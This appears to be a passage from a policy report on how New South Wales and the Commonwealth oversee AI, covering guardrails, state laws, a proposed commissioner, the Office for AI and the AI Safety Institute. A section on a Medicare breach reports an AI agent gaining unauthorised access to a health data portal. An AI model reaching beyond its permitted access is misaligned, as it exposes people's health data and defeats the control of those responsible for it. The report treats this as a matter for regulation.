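In September 2024 the Commonwealth proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI across the wider economy. Companies and agencies would have had to test their systems, keep records, allow for human oversight, tell people when AI was involved in decisions about them, and give them a way to challenge the outcome. The proposal left open whether to amend existing laws or pass a new AI Act.

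The NSW Government replied to the committee the following month and tied its review of state law to those guardrails. This was reasonable at the time because there was little point in rewriting state Acts to fit a national scheme that might change within a year.

But the federal government did not introduce the scheme. In August 2025 the federal Productivity Commission urged the government to pause the guardrails until it had reviewed the gaps in existing law, and the National AI Plan that December left them out. The plan relied on current laws and on reviewing them area by area. *Keep Australians safe*, a part of the plan published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists reviews of copyright, healthcare regulation and software used as a medical device. The Commonwealth had in effect chosen to do its own gap analysis, while NSW, which had recommended one, was waiting for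 the guardrails. It is unclear whether NSW has carried out the full review described in recommendation 8.

### Laws passed one gap at a time

The NSW parliament has closed some gaps in the law. The state already had offences covering the distribution of intimate images without consent, including altered images, but these dealt less well with images generated entirely by software. In 2025 parliament extended the law to sexually explicit deepfakes of real people, including fake audio.

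In early 2026 NSW amended its workplace safety law to deal with "digital work systems". An employer that uses software to hand out work now has to make sure the software does not endanger workers' health, for example through excessive workloads, unreasonable targets or constant monitoring. A warehouse program might give each worker the next item to fetch and shorten the time allowed whenever the average improves. The employer is responsible if the pace becomes unsafe, even though nobody decided that it should. The amendments also provide for union officials to inspect such systems when they investigate a suspected breach, a power that business groups opposed.

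The definition in that law covers algorithms, automation and ordinary software as well as AI, so an employer can't avoid the law by arguing that its rostering program isn't AI. Bennett Moses and the Business Council had both argued for roughly this type of law, although the Business Council did not welcome the result. Both changes address specific harms that people were already campaigning against. A systematic review would be more useful for gaps that few people campaign about, such as the one about named officials.

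### The Medicare breach

The Commonwealth returned to mandatory rules in 2026, for reasons largely unrelated to the states. In June, one of OpenAI's AI agents gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The federal government did not find out until September. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a federal parliamentary committee, White reported on 6 October in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

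By then, the federal government had already set up an Office of AI and, in July, proposed national rules that would make large data centres put as much power into the grid as they use, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). The rules were partly meant to simplify approvals that differ between jurisdictions. After the breach, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that laws starting in 2027 might also require AI companies to report security breaches.

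Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further on 10 November with a plan covering all companies operating in Australia that develop frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), they would have to let independent evaluators examine their models, maintain security throughout development and use, and rapidly notify the government of incidents. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. The federal AI Safety Institute would do the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

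The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of its arrangements for AI-driven cyber incidents, though it did not publish the full report. One recommendation was that agencies consider reforming the criminal law. Computer-crime offences generally require that a person intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised, which is hard to establish when a company's AI agent breaks in without being told to. The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a developer that did not take reasonable steps to prevent harm its model caused. Information Age reported that Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

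This is a gap analysis done hurriedly after the event. It also found a gap in the long-standing laws against unauthorised access, which assume that somebody intended the access. That gap is hard to close without mentioning AI, which supports the Bar Association's view.

The 2026 proposals are narrower than the 2024 guardrails, which would have covered businesses and agencies that use high-risk AI. The new standards would apply to companies that develop frontier models. They would not cover a council's fixed-rule system or a hospital's recruitment software, which remain matters for NSW. It is less clear how incident reporting would work for NSW. Developers would have to notify the federal government, but the next incident could just as easily involve an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a state system, such as the records of a public hospital in Sydney. NSW would then rely on the federal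 government to pass on the warning.

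## Who should oversee AI: the rejected commissioner and the bodies recommended instead

New South Wales has no regulator of its own for AI. On 16 July 2024, nine days before the committee's report came out, the Liberal member Jacqui Munro proposed an AI Commissioner. The committee instead recommended a Chief AI Officer, a public servant responsible for how the government itself uses AI. The difference between the two roles is smaller than it sounds, because the commissioner Munro proposed was weaker than the title suggests.

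### What each kind of body could do

Witnesses and members discussed four main kinds of body. They differ in who can give them orders, what they can do and whom they cover.

| Body | Independence | Powers | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory commissioner | High, because an Act creates the position and ministers normally can't dictate findings | Whatever the Act grants, such as demanding documents | Agencies, and companies where state law allows |
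| Chief AI Officer | Low, because the officer answers to a department head or minister | Coordinating, advising, setting internal rules | Government agencies |
| Central office | Low, because it is part of a department | Writing policy, advising, training staff | Government agencies |
| Advisory group | Mixed, because members may be outsiders but the government usually picks them | Advice only | Whatever the government refers to it |

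At a hearing on 11 March 2024, Stephen Blanks of the NSW Council for Civil Liberties argued for a commissioner "with powers to oversee, regulate and investigate", like the state's existing Information and Privacy Commissioners, according to NSW Parliament's transcript. The commissioner would cover government agencies, as well as AI in the wider community wherever the state was responsible for regulating it.

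He gave the example of cars with cameras that detect when the driver is tired. An insurer might demand the data, or the police might want it after an accident. A Chief AI Officer could perhaps write rules for the police but would have no say over the insurer or the carmaker. A state commissioner might also have little say over them, because privacy law for large companies is mostly federal.

Investigative powers are important even for overseeing the government's own use of AI. When Abigail Boyd asked whether police had assessed a facial recognition system for bias, the Department of Customer Service suggested she ask the police. A commissioner of the kind Blanks described could have demanded the test results or established that there were none.

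The best argument against a commissioner is that the state already has several oversight bodies. The Ombudsman can investigate most agencies, and exposed Revenue NSW's unlawful debt recovery without a special AI law. The Law Enforcement Conduct Commission investigates serious police misconduct. A new commissioner would overlap with both, but there is some gap to fill, because buying software without testing it for bias is not obviously misconduct.

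Kayleen Manwaring, a technology-law scholar at the University of New South Wales, described another option, putting the expertise inside existing regulators. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had hired data scientists to help it keep up with the industries it regulates. This is probably the better option for government AI in NSW, since the Ombudsman already has the powers and mainly needs people who can examine a model, but it would do less about private companies.

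Blanks also doubted that a regulator would be enough. Under consumer law, he said, both the federal regulator and the people a business has misled can take it to court. None of the bodies the committee recommended would give individuals that right to sue.

### Independent advice and the overloaded office

Sophie Farthing of the Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, proposed a permanent, independent advisory body, rather than a commissioner, for both government and regulators to consult. The federal government had set up only a temporary expert group on AI.

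Boyd's questions show why the idea appealed to people. She recalled the financial crisis, when regulators could not keep up with the people they regulated, and complained that government was spending "squillions" on IT consultants because it lacked the skills itself. An independent expert can warn an agency that a supplier's accuracy figures mean little, but the agency can still buy the product.

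Jeremy Buckingham, the chair, asked whether the state needed a ministry for digital government to coordinate its response and the reform of the affected Acts. Edward Santow, also of the Human Technology Institute, thought the Department of Customer Service had made a good start and that better coordination between departments could build on it. Jason Potts of RMIT University called a ministry "a long-term solution". He wanted faster ways for departments to learn from one another, because staff who discover a problem with a tool have little incentive to tell anyone outside their department.

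Ian Oppermann had more direct experience of doing this work centrally. He set up the state's Data Analytics Centre in 2015 and was its Chief Data Scientist until he left for an advisory firm, as InnovationAus' *Gig Guide* reported. He warned the committee that a central AI office would be overwhelmed, but also regretted that the government had lost a central group of experts.

These positions are compatible. An office that must approve every project creates a backlog, and the 2024 study had already counted at least 275 automated systems in agencies and councils. A small group that agencies can call for help does not hold up projects that don't need it. But it only sees the problems agencies bring to it, so it can't replace an investigator.

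### The votes of 16 July

According to the minutes appended to the report, Munro moved for an AI Commissioner, an AI Commission and an AI research institute. Cameron Murphy, a Labor member, had all three proposals amended. The commissioner became a Chief AI Officer (recommendation 10), the commission became an investigation into setting up an Office of AI (recommendation 11), and the research institute became a call for wider partnerships (recommendation 12).

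Although the title of commissioner suggested a watchdog, the duties listed in Munro's version were roughly those of a senior coordinator. They were nearly the same as the duties the Chief AI Officer ended up with, and did not include a power to investigate. The committee therefore rejected a different proposal from the one Blanks had made.

The change of title from commissioner to Chief AI Officer still mattered. If parliament had created the commissioner by an Act, members would have had to debate its powers, and a later parliament could have added more. A Chief AI Officer, by contrast, works in a department that a minister can reorganise if they dislike what the officer is saying.

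The wording of recommendation 11 was also weaker. To comply, the government would only have to "investigate" an office, and it could then decide against creating one.

The proposal for a research institute was weakened the most. The text kept the institute's tasks, such as testing AI models, but no longer included a body to perform them. Testing requires specialists, computing power and often the cooperation of the company that made the model, which partnerships can provide only if one of the partners has them. Recommendation 12 named a federal AI Safety Institute as one of the partners, but no such institute existed.

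Munro also tried to have the position of Chief Data Scientist restored, but lost 4-1, with two of the seven members not voting. Labor had only three members on the committee, so at least one vote against her came from another party. This is a little surprising after Oppermann's evidence, since restoring his old position would have been a cheap way to start rebuilding the expertise he found lacking. The members may have thought a Chief AI Officer made it unnecessary, but minutes of this kind don't record arguments, so their reasons are unclear.

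### Would a standing committee work better than a law?

In recommendation 9, the committee asked for a joint standing committee on technology, which would draw members from both houses of parliament and continue from one inquiry to the next. The committee argued that continuous oversight suits a fast-changing technology better than a separate statute does. Buckingham had suggested much the same at the hearing, saying the work was going to "continue forever".

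Laws about technology do go out of date. Lyria Bennett Moses, Manwaring's colleague, gave the example of a federal scheme to tax blank tapes and pass the money to the music industry. She said CDs and later formats fell outside it because parliament had legislated about tapes when the problem was copying. The example is weaker than it sounds, because the High Court struck the levy down in 1993, before it could become obsolete, on the grounds that parliament had not enacted the tax properly.

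It is less clear that a parliamentary committee would keep up. This inquiry took 13 months from referral to report, and the government's reply took another three. A standing committee would save some time because it would already be set up and its members would know the subject. It would still have to call for submissions, hold hearings and agree on a report.

Its members would also need technical help. Buckingham closed one panel of academics by telling them "my brain is full", after a morning of evidence on administrative law, deepfakes and blockchain. Bennett Moses had told the same hearing about the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which tends to hire people with doctorates in relevant fields to advise members. She said Australia had a similar body decades ago and had not recreated it. A joint committee advised by a similar unit would be much more useful than one that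 relied on whichever witnesses appeared.

The bigger problem with the argument is that a committee and a statute do different jobs. A committee can embarrass an agency in public, but it can't order the agency to switch off a system or compensate anyone. NSW already uses both for corruption. An Act gives the Independent Commission Against Corruption its powers, and a joint parliamentary committee monitors how it uses them. The fast pace of AI is a good reason to draft a law in broad terms, as Blanks had recommended, and to review it often, but it doesn't show that a committee can replace the law.

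Santow also questioned how long AI would need special arrangements. He agreed with Buckingham about the medium term, but expected that people would eventually stop thinking of AI as a separate technology. A committee on technology in general can adapt to that by moving on to something else, which a commissioner whose Act is about AI can't do.

The government did not reject recommendation 9, but a joint committee needs the agreement of both houses, and there is no sign that the NSW parliament has set one up. The federal parliament has gone further. Federal opposition members Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) announced on 20 August, in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, that the Labor government had backed their proposal for an inquiry. Its topics will include national security, productivity and whether existing laws are adequate. But a select committee normally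 ends once it has reported, so this is closer to the 2023-24 NSW inquiry than to the continuous oversight in recommendation 9.

### The Chief AI Officer

In Recommendation 10, the committee called for a Chief AI Officer for the whole government, supported by Chief AI Officers in departments and agencies, according to iTnews' *NSW gov asked to employ multiple 'chief AI officers'*.

In October 2024 the NSW government replied that it preferred accountable officials to a Chief AI Officer in every agency. An accountable official is an existing manager responsible for making sure the agency follows the rules on AI. The Commonwealth had just introduced such officials in its own agencies, so NSW could cite a working example.

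The Commonwealth has since decided to have Chief AI Officers as well as accountable officials. GovAI's *A new leadership role for a new era of public service* explains that federal agencies, apart from corporate bodies and government-owned companies, had to appoint a Chief AI Officer by 30 June 2026. NSW can therefore no longer cite federal practice as a reason to do without them.

The federal Department of Finance's *Establishing Chief AI Officers for the APS* distinguishes accountable officials, who provide the governance, from Chief AI Officers, who look for opportunities and work to increase their agency's use of AI. In a health department, for instance, the Chief AI Officer might push for software that drafts letters to patients, and the accountable official would make sure somebody had assessed the risks first. The guidance says that different people should hold the two positions where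 possible. This is sensible, because someone whose success depends on getting a tool into use is badly placed to decide that it isn't safe.

A federal-style Chief AI Officer promotes AI more than overseeing it. The committee's version combined promotion and oversight, since the aim was to "maximise the responsible use" of the technology. NSW does not appear to have appointed a Chief AI Officer for the whole government. For safety, this matters less than whether each agency has an accountable official with the authority to refuse a use of AI.

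### The Office for AI

Recommendation 11 has had the clearest result. The government supported it in principle in October 2024, and InnovationAus' *NSW government sets up centralised AI office* linked that reply to the Office for AI, which the government announced in early September 2025. That was more than 13 months after the committee reported. (The federal Office of AI, which coordinates the national response, is a separate body. The Citizen's *Australia to create Office of AI to shape national artificial intelligence rules* (2026) reported the plan for it in July 2026.)

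The NSW office is part of Digital NSW, inside the Department of Customer Service. Laura Christie, who gave the department's evidence to the inquiry, oversees the office. Its first director is Daniel Roelink, who previously ran digital strategy and investment at Digital NSW. According to iTnews' *NSW Office for AI appoints its first director*, the department was looking for 13 more staff in late October 2025 and would pay for the office out of its existing budget. It is unclear how many of them it has hired.

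Even at full strength, the office would have 14 people to advise a public sector of more than 400,000. If they had to examine every system in the 2024 study, each person would have about 20 to examine. The office doesn't approve projects, so Oppermann's warning doesn't apply to it. Agencies run their own AI, and the office writes standards, gives advice and trains public servants.

The Office for AI has produced some of what the committee wanted from a central office. Digital NSW announced in February 2026 that the office had released a new version of the AI Assessment Framework, the self-assessment for government projects. iTnews' *NSW government unveils new Office for AI* listed an operational policy among the office's tasks, and the government issued one in August 2026.

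The office is not independent, and its job includes getting agencies to use more AI. In its announcement, the NSW Government said that generative AI was expected to add about $115 billion to the Australian economy by 2030. That is the Tech Council's estimate for fast adoption, and the announcement left out the $45 billion estimate for slow adoption. A government can legitimately promote a technology that it thinks will improve services, but the people writing the safety rules work in a team whose success also depends on agencies adopting it.

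The government also set up the office for only an initial two years, so its first term ends around September 2027, about six months after the next state election. Whoever wins will have to decide what happens to the office, and could close it without passing a law. The Liberals and Nationals have promised a law guaranteeing that AI won't replace frontline public servants (Hawkesbury Gazette, *NSW Liberals Promise AI Won't Replace Frontline Workers*, 2026), but a government could easily protect those jobs without investigating faulty systems.

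### A larger review panel

At the same time, the government changed the AI Review Committee, its advisory panel for riskier projects. Santow became the committee's first independent chair on 3 September 2025, and seven new members brought it to 16. One of the new members was Nicholas Davis, who co-directs the Human Technology Institute with Santow. The institute had asked for a permanent, independent source of expertise, and the committee is the closest thing the state has to one.

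The panel falls short of Farthing's proposal. It reviews projects agencies refer to it, whereas she wanted a body that regulators could consult as well. It also depends on the department for staff. The Office for AI was supposed to support it, but Digital NSW now says that "NSW GovAI" coordinates referrals, and it is unclear whether this is a new name for the office or a different team.

The new members include Rodney Smith, the assistant police commissioner in charge of state intelligence, and Ajoy Ghosh, a director of Amnesty International Australia. There is a case for having a police officer on the panel, because police know things about police technology that outsiders don't. Smith would presumably have to step aside if the police submitted a facial recognition system. Having both Smith and Ghosh on the panel should lead to better arguments.

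### The AI Safety Institute

The federal AI Safety Institute in recommendation 12 did not yet exist in July 2024. That May, Australia had signed the Seoul Declaration, which committed it to advancing the science of AI safety with other countries. Perhaps the members expected Australia to set up an institute soon, or thought the commitment meant it already had one.

The federal government announced the institute in November 2025, according to Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*. That December, officials were still asking ministers to note their approach to setting it up, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' ministerial briefing *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) shows. Kate Conroy, a philosopher who also leads work on responsible AI for the Royal Australian Air Force, became its head in 2026, according to Daily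 Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government’s AI Safety Institute*.

Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the federal industry department and is not a regulator. It describes its work as testing new models, helping regulators respond to emerging harms and shaping how companies develop AI. It employs technical specialists, has agreements with leading AI companies and takes part in joint tests with other countries, including one on whether AI agents leak data or commit fraud.

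This is much of what Munro's research institute would have done, and a national body is probably better placed to do it. A state institute would have had to persuade companies in California to give it access to their models, and would have repeated tests that a national body could do once. NSW now has the partner it needed to test models, though it came two years late.

The federal institute is less likely to help with tools that NSW agencies build or adapt for themselves, because it focuses on advanced models and their risks to the whole country. It is also unclear whether NSW has any arrangement to send it such work. For example, the Department of Education might want an outsider to check how often NSWEduChat, its school chatbot, gives students the full answer when it should ask them a question. The state's own panel can review the department's risk assessment, but someone would still have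 to test the chatbot.
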